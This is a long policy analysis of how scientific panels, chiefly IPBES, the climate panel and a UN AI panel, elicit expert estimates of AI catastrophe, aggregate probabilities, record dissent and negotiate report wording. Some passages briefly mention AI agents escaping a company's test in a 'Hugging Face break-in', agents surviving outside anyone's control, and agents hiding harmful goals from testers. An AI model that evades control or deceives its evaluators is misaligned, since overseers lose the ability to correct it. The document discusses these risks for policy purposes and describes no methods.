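In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) studied arguments instead of survey answers. They used several AI models to extract chains of premises from what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic chains to find the premises at which the chains first diverged. For existential risk, 40 per cent of these root disagreements were about causes, 26 per cent about forecasts, 19 per cent about current facts and only 11 per cent about values.

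Yampolskiy and LeCun both regard human extinction as unacceptable and broadly agree about what AI can do today. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether many well-behaved AI systems could restrain a bad one.

The guests on one podcast are not a fair sample of experts, and people don't always state their values. Koçak and colleagues tried to account for unstated values by having the models infer unstated premises, but a model can infer something the speaker never meant. Still, their result agrees with that of the adversarial collaboration, where people had weeks to bring up their values. It suggests that most of the dispute over catastrophic risk is about how the world works, so evidence could in principle reduce it, though that evidence may take a long time to arrive.

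### Two positions from November 2026

On 10 November 2026 two groups published conflicting views of where AI is going. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project, known for its scenario "AI 2027", moved its forecasts much earlier. All the authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow it down. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research.

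The AI Futures Project revises its forecasts often. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one author's median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than give up AI for coding. By the summer, the project's dates had moved only slightly earlier. Frequent revision is a good habit, but a panel that quotes such a forecast must say when it was made.

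Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to transform society, but they think how fast people and organisations change will limit its effects more than how fast the technology progresses. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume this will lead to superintelligence. They want a range of defences, above all a society that can withstand failures and recover from them.

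The two positions are more compatible than their tone suggests. The AI Futures Project mainly forecasts what AI will be able to do, while Kapoor and colleagues mainly predict what will happen once AI can do it. Both could be right if very capable systems arrive in 2027 and most hospitals and ministries still work much as before in 2030. The cruxes below are questions whose answers would matter to at least one side.

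| Crux | Why it matters | What a panel could watch |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI keep speeding up AI research? | The short timelines depend on it | Whether leading models improve faster once AI does most of the research, or a shortage of computing power or good ideas holds them back |
| Will skill at tasks with checkable answers carry over to open-ended work? | Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between the two | Outside experts' grades for AI's open-ended work, year by year |
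| Can organisations slow the effects of AI that outperforms their staff? | If they can't, the main argument for gradual change fails | The time between a new ability and its widespread use |
| Does a catastrophe require widespread use? | If it doesn't, slow adoption offers little protection | How many serious incidents begin inside AI companies, and how fast others contain them |

Neither side has settled the last crux, which matters most to a panel on catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in began in a company's own test, before any customer had adopted the model responsible for most of it. But people outside the company noticed the agents and cut them off, which is the kind of resilience Kapoor and colleagues recommend.

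Readers will know by the end of 2027 whether the AI Futures Project's main forecast came true. Kapoor and colleagues' central claim has no such date, and almost any delay could count as a bottleneck. A panel could ask them how fast AI would have to spread to change their minds.

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts seem to disagree with both groups about timing. The Institute reports that their median date for artificial general intelligence, if it arrives this century, is 2050. But the Institute's definition requires a system that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times their cost, and the experts were forecasting when most of their panel will agree that it exists. An AI that could replace the best AI researchers might not meet that standard for years. Some of the 23-year gap between the forecasts therefore comes from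 differences in what people were asked to forecast. An AI risk panel should make sure people are answering the same question before it reports that they disagree.

### How to collect estimates

Structured expert elicitation is a set procedure for collecting numerical judgements when data are lacking. Ecologists often use the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), which Hemming and colleagues (2018) explain in *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol*.

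1. *Investigate.* Each expert receives the same question and background material and answers privately. For a probability, they give the lowest plausible value, the highest and then their best estimate. Asking for the extremes first discourages people from fixing on one number too early.
2. *Discuss.* A facilitator shows everyone the answers without names. The experts explain the differences, share evidence and clear up ambiguous wording. They don't have to agree.
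3. *Estimate.* Each expert answers again, still privately, and can change their numbers without anyone knowing.
4. *Aggregate.* The facilitator combines the second answers, usually by taking a plain average.

The first three steps suit an AI panel well. They limit the influence of famous or senior members, and the discussion often reveals that two people were answering different questions. For example, the claim that an AI system can avoid being shut down could mean that it can rent computers and copy itself onto them, or that it can break into secure data centres, which is much harder.

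Wording can also mislead the people who report the results. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported one result as the probability of a scenario, but it had asked respondents what share of the panel would later say that the scenario had come closest to the truth. Readers noticed the difference, and the Institute corrected its report.

The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed another way to do the last step. Before the real questions, each expert answers calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the organisers know but the experts don't. For each one, the expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value nine times in ten. Experts get more weight for being well calibrated and for giving narrow ranges, and those whose calibration is too poor get none.

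Suppose two experts each answer ten calibration questions. The first expert's ranges contain nine of the true values, about as many as they should. The second's contain only four, which would happen to a well-calibrated person about once in 7,000 attempts, so the second expert is badly overconfident, whatever their credentials. Poor calibration is common. Colson and Cooke's 2018 review of 33 such exercises reported that 227 of 320 experts failed a standard test of calibration.

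An AI panel could use Cooke's method for questions with good substitutes, such as next year's test scores or the number of reported incidents. It should not use the resulting weights for forecasts of catastrophe, because the 2022 tournament found no link between accuracy on short-range questions and views on long-term risk.

### What biodiversity experts said

Biodiversity researchers have shown how much the choice of respondents can matter. *Expert perspectives on global biodiversity loss and its drivers and impacts on people* (Isbell et al., 2022) surveyed 3,331 experts who study biodiversity in 187 countries, asking each about the species and ecosystems they knew best. The experts estimated that about 30 per cent of species have become threatened or extinct since 1500, with a range of 16 to 50 per cent. They expected the share to reach 37 per cent by 2100 if current trends continue, or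 fall to 25 per cent with much greater conservation efforts.

Women gave higher estimates of the losses than men, and experts from the global South gave higher estimates than those from the North. Women and experts from the South also put less emphasis on creating new protected areas. Isbell and colleagues suggest that these differences arise partly because these experts more often study the most threatened species and habitats. If so, the differences reflect real knowledge, and a team mostly of men from rich countries would have missed some of it even if no member were biased.

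The survey also shows that an expert average can differ considerably from a calculation. IPBES calculated that 1 million species are threatened, about 12 per cent of the 8.1 million it assumed to exist, which is below the bottom of the experts' range. The survey included species that have already died out, and the two estimates may weight insects differently, but officials would get very different impressions of the threat depending on which estimate they saw.

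Isbell's survey was not part of an IPBES assessment, and IPBES itself has made little use of formal elicitation. Most of its assessments rely on discussion among the authors, although its advice that authors write down confidence grades before discussing them resembles the first step of the IDEA protocol. The 2018 assessment of the Americas used a modified Delphi process, in which experts revise their answers over several rounds, to rate trends in nature's contributions. In a formal elicitation on pollinators, 20 experts scored the causes and risks of decline by region, but they published it as a separate study in 2021, five years after governments approved the IPBES assessment. An AI panel can learn little from IPBES about formal elicitation and would do better to learn from the forecasters.

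### An average that nobody believes

Suppose ten members of an AI panel estimate the chance of a catastrophe by some date. Five say 0.1 per cent and five say 20 per cent. The arithmetic mean is (5 × 0.1 + 5 × 20) ÷ 10, or about 10 per cent.

Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 0.1 per cent becomes 0.001 ÷ 0.999, or about 0.001, and 20 per cent becomes 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. With two groups of equal size, the geometric mean is the square root of the product of the two odds, about 0.0158, which is a probability of about 1.6 per cent.

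| Method | Result | When it makes sense | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 10% | The reader thinks one group is right and can't tell which | A few very high estimates |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 1.6% | Everyone is making a rough guess at the same number from similar evidence | A few estimates very close to zero |
| Median | Anywhere from 0.1% to 20%; by convention, the midpoint of 10% | Most estimates lie near the middle | One extra person, when the group is evenly split |

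The arithmetic mean gives a risk six times as high as the geometric mean of the odds, and no member of the panel believes either number. Small changes in the group can also change the result a great deal. If one sceptic said one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the arithmetic mean would hardly move, but the geometric mean of the odds would fall by half, to 0.8 per cent. If an eleventh member joined, the median would jump to either 0.1 or 20 per cent, depending on which side the new member took.

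Averaging often works well. In the 2022 tournament, the median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate on the resolved questions than the typical individual's forecasts. Averages help most when people make different mistakes that partly cancel out, and much less when people hold two incompatible theories, because one theory may be right and the average far from the truth.

An official who finds the two groups equally believable could reasonably use 10 per cent as her own estimate, but she should make that judgement herself. If the panel publishes only the 10 per cent, it makes the judgement for her and hides that half its members think the risk is a hundredth of that size.

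### What to print instead

The panel should print every estimate, without names, so that readers can see the spread. Where the estimates cluster, the panel should describe each cluster, give its members' reasons in words they accept, and list the observations that would change their minds. For the ten members above, the entry might look like this, with reasons taken from the adversarial collaboration.

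| | Five members | Five members |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 0.1% | 20% |
| Main reasons | The world usually changes slowly; killing most people would be hard even for advanced AI; society will respond to warnings | AI far more capable than people may come soon; it may develop harmful goals; less intelligent species have often fared badly when a more intelligent one arrived |
| What would raise the estimate | Agents survive for weeks outside anyone's control; governments ignore a serious incident | Agents hide harmful goals from the best available tests |
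| What would lower it | Capabilities level off for several years | Outside testers repeatedly fail to make very capable agents misbehave; strong rules come into force and companies obey them |

The entry should also give the exact question, the date, the number of people invited and the number who answered. Readers can calculate an average themselves from the individual estimates, which they couldn't recover if the entry gave only the average.

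A good crux is an observation that one side expects and the other doesn't. Suppose the panel asks whether outside evaluators will find by 2030 that AI agents can survive on their own. If both sides think this equally likely, the answer can't be expected to narrow the gap between their estimates in percentage points, because each side's possible future estimates must average out to its present one.

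For example, a pessimist whose current estimate is 20 per cent might give a 70 per cent chance that evaluators will find such agents. Her estimate would rise to 26 per cent if they did and fall to 6 per cent if they didn't. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.1 per cent might give a 10 per cent chance that they will, and would move to 0.55 per cent if they did and 0.05 per cent if they didn't. Each person's numbers are consistent with their current estimate (0.7 × 26 + 0.3 × 6 = 20, and 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.1). If the evaluators find nothing, the gap shrinks from about 20 percentage points to 6. If they find such agents, it widens to about 25 points, though the sceptic's estimate rises more than fivefold. The panel learns something from either result, and members who wrote down their numbers in advance can't easily pretend that they expected it all along.

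The climate panel already does part of this. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) explains that the panel's authors can set out alternative interpretations when they disagree. They also use standard terms for likelihood, but no such term could show how the ten members above disagree, because "unlikely" would be true of every estimate.

A panel should collect experts' private estimates before it starts to negotiate the text. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) warn that politics is especially likely to dilute findings when governments help to assign likelihoods to future scenarios. They mention accusations that the climate panel made its predictions too optimistic for the sake of compromise. Negotiators cannot change the estimates that experts have already submitted, but they can still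 try to keep them out of the report.

### Precision, track records and the choice of experts

Critics of such numbers have a point when they complain that "20 per cent" sounds like a measurement when it is only an opinion. A reader commenting on the tournament announcement pointed out that members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about six orders of magnitude lower when the Forecasting Research Institute asked for odds, such as one in a million, instead of percentages. The Institute hasn't shown how much the format affects experts' estimates. One of its staff thought it affected the tournament's participants less, because most experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities.

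A panel can reduce the problem by asking for each estimate in both forms and showing experts what they have said. Someone who answers 0.1 per cent should see that this means one in 1,000, and may want to reconsider. The panel should also ask for ranges and round the results. It shouldn't replace numbers with phrases like "a small but real risk", even if they sound more modest. One expert may use that phrase for one in ten and another for one in 100,000, and nobody would notice that they disagree.

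The lack of test questions is harder to solve. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe this as a field with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies". Nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes, and success in forecasting results on mathematics benchmarks may not carry over. So the panel shouldn't present these estimates as forecasts of proven quality, but it can test steps in the arguments behind them. If a member's estimate of 20 per cent depends on agents learning to deceive their testers by 2028, everyone can check in 2028 whether they have. If they haven't and the estimate is unchanged, other members can ask why.

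Any average depends on which experts are chosen. If the panel held the same two opinions as before but had eight sceptics and two pessimists, the arithmetic mean would fall from 10 to 4 per cent. With two sceptics and eight pessimists, it would rise to 16 per cent. Whoever appoints the members could therefore set the headline figure without changing anyone's mind. A record of clusters is harder to manipulate because both opinions and their reasons would be the same in all three cases, and only the number of people beside each would change.

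Readers would still be tempted to treat those numbers as a vote, so the panel should state plainly that its members aren't a random sample. It could also put the same questions to a few hundred outside experts, chosen by a published rule, and report the results by field, employer, gender and region. Readers would want to know if people who work for AI companies gave lower estimates than everyone else, even though that alone wouldn't show who was right. If all the experts who share a particular view refused to answer, the panel should report that too, because the remaining estimates would make experts appear to agree much more than they do.

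## Reviewing, approving and updating the report

A panel can carefully grade its claims and record its members' disagreements, then lose much of that work during revision. IPBES lets governments settle the wording of its summaries, while the UN AI Panel leaves the wording to its own members. Either group can remove a finding that the evidence supports, though usually for different reasons.

### From first draft to approved summary

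A standard IPBES assessment goes through two rounds of outside review. Experts comment on the first draft, and then experts and governments comment on the second. Governments comment again on the final draft before the Plenary meets. The authors respond, and IPBES posts the comments and responses on its website once the assessment is complete.

*Summary of the Twelfth Session of the Plenary* (Bansard, Bertram and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts who wrote the business assessment had to answer more than 6,000 comments. Future Earth's *IPBES 12th Plenary* puts the number of experts at 79, which makes an average of about 76 comments for each unpaid expert.

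In the 2025 midterm review, Stott and colleagues found that 73 per cent of all survey respondents rated the review process effective, but only 56 per cent of authors and fellows (newer experts who work alongside the authors) did. Some respondents complained that authors had too little time to make full use of the comments. Reviewers often don't find out what happened to their suggestions, so the same objections come back in the next round and again in the Plenary. A panel could prevent some of this repetition by replying to each reviewer before the next round begins.

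In the Plenary, delegates go through the summary line by line in a working group, with the authors in the room. *Summary of Key Themes and Observations from the IPBES12 Meeting* (Groom, Kontoleon and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate over every word and phrase, and praises the chairs and authors for keeping it moving. When delegates can't agree, the chair puts the disputed words in square brackets and returns to them later, or sends the people who care most about them to a smaller group. The Plenary approves the summary by consensus.

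The Plenary treats the chapters much more lightly, "accepting" them as a whole without negotiating the wording. It expects the authors to make any editorial changes needed to match the approved summary. This seems backwards, since a summary should follow from its chapters. An AI panel that copied the practice should at least publish a list of the changes.

### What governments change

*IPBES 12 Highlights* for 4 February (Bansard, Bertram and colleagues, 2026) records how delegates in Manchester revised the first key messages of the business assessment. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 9–16 December 2024* gives similar detail from the Windhoek session on the Transformative Change Assessment, which covered the underlying causes of nature's decline and ways to reverse it.

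| Subject | Draft | After negotiation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions in which businesses operate (2026) | They "are not compatible" with a just and sustainable future | The "external" conditions are not "always" compatible with one | A much weaker claim, which also directs attention away from the businesses themselves |
| Why businesses fail to act (2026) | They lack awareness | They fail to act "in part" because they lack awareness | More accurate |
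| Subsidies to sectors that drive nature's decline (2024) | "Repurposing" them | "Eliminating, phasing out, or reforming" them | More options, but no promise that the money will go to something better |

The word "always" probably matters most. The draft described a general conflict between business conditions and a sustainable future, while the approved sentence would be true even if the conflict were rare. A confidence term wouldn't alert readers to this change. The approved sentence could even be given a higher confidence term than the draft, because a weaker claim is easier to support.

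The authors proposed that wording themselves after several governments asked for more nuance. They did something similar the next day, according to Bansard, Bertram and colleagues' *IPBES 12 Highlights* for 5 February 2026. The draft listed "requiring" businesses to disclose information among the priority actions, which some delegates found too prescriptive. The authors offered "collecting and sharing comparable information" instead, with disclosure as one way to do it. That change is easier to defend, because IPBES isn't supposed to prescribe policy and "requiring" reads like advice to pass a law.

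Authors refuse some of the changes that governments request. One government wanted the summary to say that larger companies have larger effects on biodiversity, and the authors refused because size is a poor guide to impact. They rejected another addition because the underlying chapter didn't support it. These refusals are the main protection for the science, and they depend on having authors present who know the chapters well and are willing to argue late into the night.

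Governments also strengthen the text at times during approval. At members' repeated requests, the business summary draws attention to alternatives to conventional economic growth, including degrowth. Governments also approved the 2024 summary's discussion of how capitalism and neoliberalism may contribute to the loss of nature.

Approval tends to make the text longer. The version of the business summary discussed in Manchester had about 14,000 words, against a limit of 8,500, and the authors explained that their latest edits in response to governments had made it longer.

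### What approval buys

Line-by-line approval takes a lot of work, but it makes governments share responsibility for the findings. A minister who dislikes a sentence in the summary has to explain why her own delegation accepted it. The people Stott and colleagues consulted valued the process for the legitimacy and scientific credibility it gives. The Global Assessment later influenced the Kunming-Montreal framework of 2022, the world's main agreement on biodiversity. But Stott and colleagues also point to the media attention the assessment received, so it is hard to tell how much of its influence came from approval.

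A government's ownership of the report can end when the government changes its mind. The United States was a founding member of IPBES and, like any other member, could object to a sentence. In January 2026 it announced that it would withdraw. Bansard and colleagues report that David Obura, the IPBES chair, confirmed the news to delegates in Manchester and urged other members to help raise $2.5 million a year to cover the budget shortfall. France, Japan and Britain pledged extra money. Six countries joined at the same session, so IPBES still has more than 150 members.

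The United States also voted against the appointment of the UN AI Panel's members, although no government approves that panel's findings. Neither procedure has secured American support, so an AI panel shouldn't accept line-by-line approval in the hope of winning it. American absence is also more serious for AI, because the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. A biodiversity treaty can achieve a good deal without the United States, but it is hard to see how governments could manage the most capable AI systems without it.

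### Why the sessions are getting harder

Stott and colleagues heard that negotiations over the summaries are becoming more adversarial and taking longer, and that delegates challenge some of the scientific findings as the authors present them. At the Windhoek session, delegates had set aside 16 hours for the summary of the Nexus Assessment, which covers the links among biodiversity, water, food, health and climate. They needed about twice that, even though governments had already commented on the draft in three review rounds. They argued over meat, armed conflict, trade and whether the title should mention climate change. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 12 December 2024* records that a regional group and some members also objected to terms that singled out certain developing countries. Some participants found the final text "overly caveated", although the Bulletin's analysts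 thought the experts had kept its scientific integrity.

Brazil then reopened the other summary on the last day. Its only delegate couldn't be in two working groups at once, so he had reserved the right to return to anything he missed. He wanted to delete a paragraph on unequal exchange between countries that produce goods and countries that consume them. He also wanted the summary to state that only two or three published articles supported scaling down production and consumption. That is a fair scientific point if true, but he also objected on non-scientific grounds, calling the passage a "red line" for his government because readers might take it as support for particular trade measures. Luxembourg's delegate, who was also alone, replied that red lines "do not come from us, they come from science".

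A small group that included Brazil and some of the authors agreed on four changes, which were milder than many people had feared. The European Union's delegate still spoke of "a loss of trust". Douglas Beard, who co-chaired the Nexus negotiations, warned that it could become harder to find experts willing to volunteer years of work if governments treated the results this way.

Consensus makes such episodes likely because any delegation can hold up any sentence. Suppose that each of 150 governments has a 1 per cent chance of objecting to a given sentence, and that they decide independently. The chance that nobody objects is 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 22 per cent. In practice, governments don't decide independently, and most objections lead to a new wording instead of a deletion. Still, most sentences will draw at least one objection even if each government rarely objects, and sentences about uncertain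 or costly dangers will probably draw more than others.

Language adds to the difficulty. When the Plenary came to approve the business summary in Manchester, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Niger complained that the full summary was not yet available in all the UN's official languages. Some of the working group's sessions had also been held only in English. Delegations find it hard to regard a text as their own when they have to negotiate its finer points in a foreign language.

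Stott and colleagues gathered their evidence in the ten months after the Windhoek meeting, which had gone very badly and was still fresh in people's memories. The Manchester session, with only one summary to approve, was calmer and went fairly well. Two meetings are too few to show a trend, but IPBES has taken the problem seriously enough to plan its next two summaries one after the other instead of in parallel.

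### The ice sheets and the limits of consensus

Scientists can also leave out an important warning without any government asking them to. In the best-known example, the climate panel's 2007 report projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, depending on emissions. That range excluded any rapid increase in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea, because scientists did not understand the process well enough to model it. The range in the panel's 2001 report had reached 88 centimetres. The two ranges weren't directly comparable, but someone who looked only at the numbers might have thought the danger had shrunk.

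In *The Limits of Consensus* (*Science*, 2007), Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues argued that when a panel emphasises consensus, policymakers fix on its numbers for the outcomes it expects and pay less attention to more extreme possibilities. They wanted the climate panel to give evidence from observations, theory and the distant past comparable weight to evidence from models, and to use more expert elicitation.

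The climate panel disclosed the omission, which is a reasonable defence. It stated in its summary that the range left out rapid changes in ice flow, that the upper end would rise by 10 to 20 centimetres if the ice loss seen in recent years grew in step with temperature, and that larger values could not be excluded. The panel declined to give an upper bound because it knew too little to calculate one, and critics could rightly have attacked a made-up number.

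But readers can easily overlook a caveat next to a precise range, so the criticism is fair even though the panel hid nothing. An engineer planning a sea wall, for example, needs a height, and 59 centimetres was the highest figure in the table.

The climate panel took 14 years to find a better way to handle the problem. Its 2021 summary gave a likely range for sea level, then stated separately that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high. It labelled this statement "low confidence" and attributed the uncertainty to how ice sheets behave. Governments approved the statement during their line-by-line review. So a consensus text can include a poorly understood extreme outcome if the authors present it as a separate finding, with a number and a confidence label.

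The UN AI Panel could easily repeat the 2007 mistake. All 40 members can agree on a statement about the length of software tasks AI can complete, because somebody has measured it. They are much less likely to agree on what happens when AI systems become far more capable than people. If only the first kind of statement includes numbers, readers will remember the numbers. The preliminary report warns of catastrophic outcomes without giving a range, date or confidence term, so its warning is more like the caveat about the ice than the 2021 sentence.

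### Who can change an AI report

No government can edit the UN AI Panel's text. The members had "full discretion" over the report's content, according to its disclaimer. Three people from the United Nations University helped with drafting and editing, and according to a footnote they answer to the Panel on substance and wording. This partly provides the firewall between the secretariat and the science that Tucker and colleagues asked for. Nine rapporteurs from UN bodies also took part, but the footnote does not cover them.

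The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, presumably meaning "unanimous". The slip is trivial, but it occurs in the one sentence where governments can learn how far the members agree, and a careful outside reader would probably have caught it. The members also don't explain in the disclaimer how many of them must object before a finding is removed.

The International AI Safety Report has clearer rules, which the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) summarises. Its writers must report disagreement in the wider field, and the report can also note dissent among its contributors. A panel whose members all agree must still report disagreement among other experts, and a member may object to a sentence on which the rest of the field has no view.

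In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed giving governments more say than the UN eventually did. An expert committee would write the annual report, and a council of 40 member states would approve it, by consensus if possible and by a two-thirds vote if not. Any state on the council could record its dissent in a footnote, but changing the text would require the support of two-thirds of the council. They acknowledge that allowing a vote departs from the climate panel's consensus rule, and justify it mainly by the need to publish every year.

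| | Who can change the text | How they settle disagreement | What a dissenter can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPBES summary | Governments, usually with the authors' agreement | Consensus among governments | Hold up the sentence, or have a statement recorded in the report of the meeting |
| UN AI Panel | The 40 members | "Broad consensus", with no stated threshold | Rely on the general disclaimer |
| International AI Safety Report | The writers, under the Chair | They seek consensus, and the Chair has the final say | Ask for the dissenting view to appear in the report |
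| Proposal by Morse and colleagues | The experts, or two-thirds of a council of states | A two-thirds vote if consensus fails | Add a footnote, if the dissenter is a state on the council |

Under the Oxford proposal, Brazil alone could not have reopened the text in Windhoek, but it could have put its objection in a footnote. Egypt's delegate made a similar suggestion at the time, to print Brazil's comments in the meeting report and leave the summary unchanged. Brazil insisted on changes to the text, and then also had a statement about trade law recorded in the report. IPBES therefore already gives governments an informal way to dissent.

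A serious weakness of the two-thirds rule is that 27 of the 40 states could rewrite a finding over the experts' objections, and nothing in the proposal requires the new wording to match the evidence. An IPBES author who refuses an unsupported change needs only a few governments on her side, because changing the text requires consensus. Under the Oxford rule she would need 14 states to vote with her or abstain. This might not matter for a finding about languages or schools, but 27 governments could well share an interest in softening one about surveillance.

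The footnotes in the proposal are also for states, not for individual experts. To handle disagreements among experts, Morse and colleagues would have the expert committee agree on the annual report by consensus but, by custom, include "all credible positions" on an issue. Making experts agree on a description of the dispute instead of its answer is a good idea. But under a consensus rule, one stubborn member could keep a rival position out by denying that it is credible.

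### Should dissenters sign their names?

A panel could go further and let any member publish a signed statement against a particular finding. The UN AI Panel's disclaimer instead covers all 40 members equally, so a reader can't tell whether everyone accepts the passage on loss of control or several members think it is wrong. Readers would learn from signed statements which findings members contested, how many did so and why. The rest of the report would also be more convincing, since members presumably accept the findings they could have objected to but didn't.

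Printed dissents could also improve the main text. When members have no way to dissent, those who dislike a sentence have to bargain over it until it is vague enough for them to sign. A member who can print her objection has less reason to do that, so the majority can write what it thinks. Members could object just as plainly whether they think the report is alarmist or complacent.

The best argument against signed statements is that interested parties will use them. A company facing regulation would quote the one member who disagreed and leave out the other 39. Some members would probably dissent for the attention. Members might also stop looking for common ground once they know they can each write their own paragraph, and a report with forty dissents would be no use to a busy ministry.

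Signing is also riskier for some members than for others. The Panel's members have promised not to take instructions from any government, but they still have employers, research grants and families. A member from a country that punishes criticism may not dare to sign a statement her government dislikes, or may be pressured to sign one it likes. If so, who signs would depend on courage and pressure as well as scientific opinion.

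Most of these problems have partial remedies. The panel can limit each dissenting statement to one finding and a few hundred words, require it to cite evidence, print the number of signatories beside the number of members who supported the finding, and let the majority reply briefly. Companies will quote dissenters even if the report omits their dissents, because members can already talk to journalists. If the report includes a dissent, readers will also see the majority's reply.

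The pressure on individual members is harder to deal with. Anonymous estimates, like those in the surveys of expert disagreement, protect people who can't speak openly, but when an argument is anonymous, readers can't check whether its author has an interest in the matter. A panel could collect estimates without names and ask for names only on the arguments. The case for signed statements seems stronger for catastrophic risk than for most subjects. If the panel overestimates or underestimates the danger, governments need to know that some of its members saw the mistake, and why.

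### How fast is the fast track?

IPBES introduced its fast-track assessments to give governments answers sooner. Bansard and colleagues put the standard process at four years and the business assessment, the first on the fast track, at a little more than two. Future Earth puts the business assessment at three years, probably because it counts from a different starting date. Governments approved the scope of the assessment in July 2022 and its summary in February 2026, more than three and a half years later. The idea for the assessment goes back to a 2018 decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity.

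A fast-track assessment costs about half as much as a standard one and has one review round. Stott and colleagues heard that the short timetable made meetings hard to schedule and left authors less time to exchange ideas, combine different disciplines and kinds of knowledge, and work out what policymakers needed. At Manchester, some participants worried about the strain on the experts and about governments having fewer chances to comment. Others liked having a faster option for a subject on which both science and policy are changing.

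IPBES has responded mostly by adding reviews back. It gave governments an extra review of the business summary in 2025. In February 2026 the Plenary allowed governments an additional review of the chapters and summaries of the next two fast-track assessments, and it asked for a study of experience with the format so far. These government reviews may prevent a dispute in the Plenary, but they do less to catch scientific errors than another round with outside experts would.

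The business assessment passed the Plenary without the problems seen in Windhoek, but this is little evidence of how well the fast track works. Its summary was the only one on the agenda and dealt mainly with methods of measurement, which delegates had expected to be less controversial.

Even the fast track would be far too slow for AI. If the software tasks that AI can complete keep doubling in length every four to seven months, they will grow 11-fold to 64-fold over two years. Over four months, the time the UN AI Panel took from its first meeting to its preliminary report, they will grow only 1.5-fold to 2-fold. A report on current capabilities can still be roughly right after four months, but after two years it would describe systems that few people use.

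The Panel gave up outside review to work this quickly. In its account of how it wrote the report, it mentions no round of comments from experts outside the Panel. It presents the report as a foundation for later "wider consultation with external experts". Skipping outside review is acceptable for a report with "preliminary" in its title, provided readers notice the word, but it would be much harder to defend for the full report in 2027.

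A complete IPBES-style review might not be practical even then. If the Panel received as many comments as the business assessment did, each of its 40 members would have 150 to answer. The Panel could instead ask several outside specialists to check each chapter within two weeks, and allow more time to review the few findings that governments are most likely to act on.

### What a thematic brief gains and loses

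The UN AI Panel can move even faster with its thematic briefs, which each cover one subject. The first, on loss of control, came out in September 2026, less than four weeks after the investigations of the Hugging Face break-in. An annual report would have reached governments months later. The Panel plans more briefs, on subjects such as child safety, the environment and how well different rules for AI work.

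A brief is also short enough for a minister to read, and members with the relevant expertise can write it while the others work on the main report. If it is wrong, the Panel can replace it without reopening everything else.

The main drawback of a brief is that it gives readers less perspective than a full report. A full report has to cover jobs, schools and languages as well as rogue agents, so readers can see how much space each gets. A brief covers one danger, and an alarming incident in the news is a more obvious choice than a harm that builds up slowly. A brief about a recent event also has to rely on whatever evidence exists at the time, which for the September brief came largely from the company responsible for the incident. Outside experts have little time to object when a brief is written in a few weeks.

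IPBES is considering two lighter formats that avoid some of these problems. Synthesis reports would be much shorter than assessments and have fewer authors. Technical papers would have no summary for policymakers and would not need the Plenary's approval. Both would draw on completed IPBES assessments, so most of the evidence would already have been reviewed. IPBES hasn't used either format yet. An AI panel could do the same with briefs that draw on its last annual report, and clearly mark any claim that is new since then.

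Delegates in Manchester asked how much influence a document would have without government approval, and IPBES has some reason to worry. In 2021 it held a joint workshop with the climate panel on biodiversity and climate change. The Plenary thanked the organisers but neither welcomed the workshop report nor formally took note of it, and the report carries a notice that the Plenary had not reviewed or endorsed it. This matters less for the UN AI Panel because governments don't approve its annual report either, so a brief has no less official status than the annual report. The brief's influence depends on whether people trust the Panel's members.

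Morse and colleagues suggest a sensible way to combine speed with checking. A working group would publish an urgent report as a preliminary draft as soon as its own members approved it. The final version would follow after consultation with the full expert committee. Governments would have a report within weeks and would know it might change. Newspapers may report the draft and ignore the correction, so the final version should open with a list of what changed and why.

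Publishing frequently also makes it harder to keep current documents consistent, a problem IPBES rarely has. The September brief defined "loss of control", a term the July report had used without a definition. An official who reads both can't be sure the new definition applies to the older text. The Panel has promised to update the report progressively through the year. It could settle such questions by keeping one dated online version, with every change listed and the old versions still available.

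At the IPBES meeting in Manchester, a delegate wanted to replace the summary's figures on harmful subsidies with newer ones from the UN Environment Programme. Others objected because the newer figures had come out after the authors finished the chapters. The objection was reasonable, since nobody had reviewed those figures as part of the assessment. A subsidy figure that is a year or two old is usually good enough, but an AI panel would do better to print the reviewed figure with its date and put the newer one beside it, with a note that nobody outside the panel has checked it yet.
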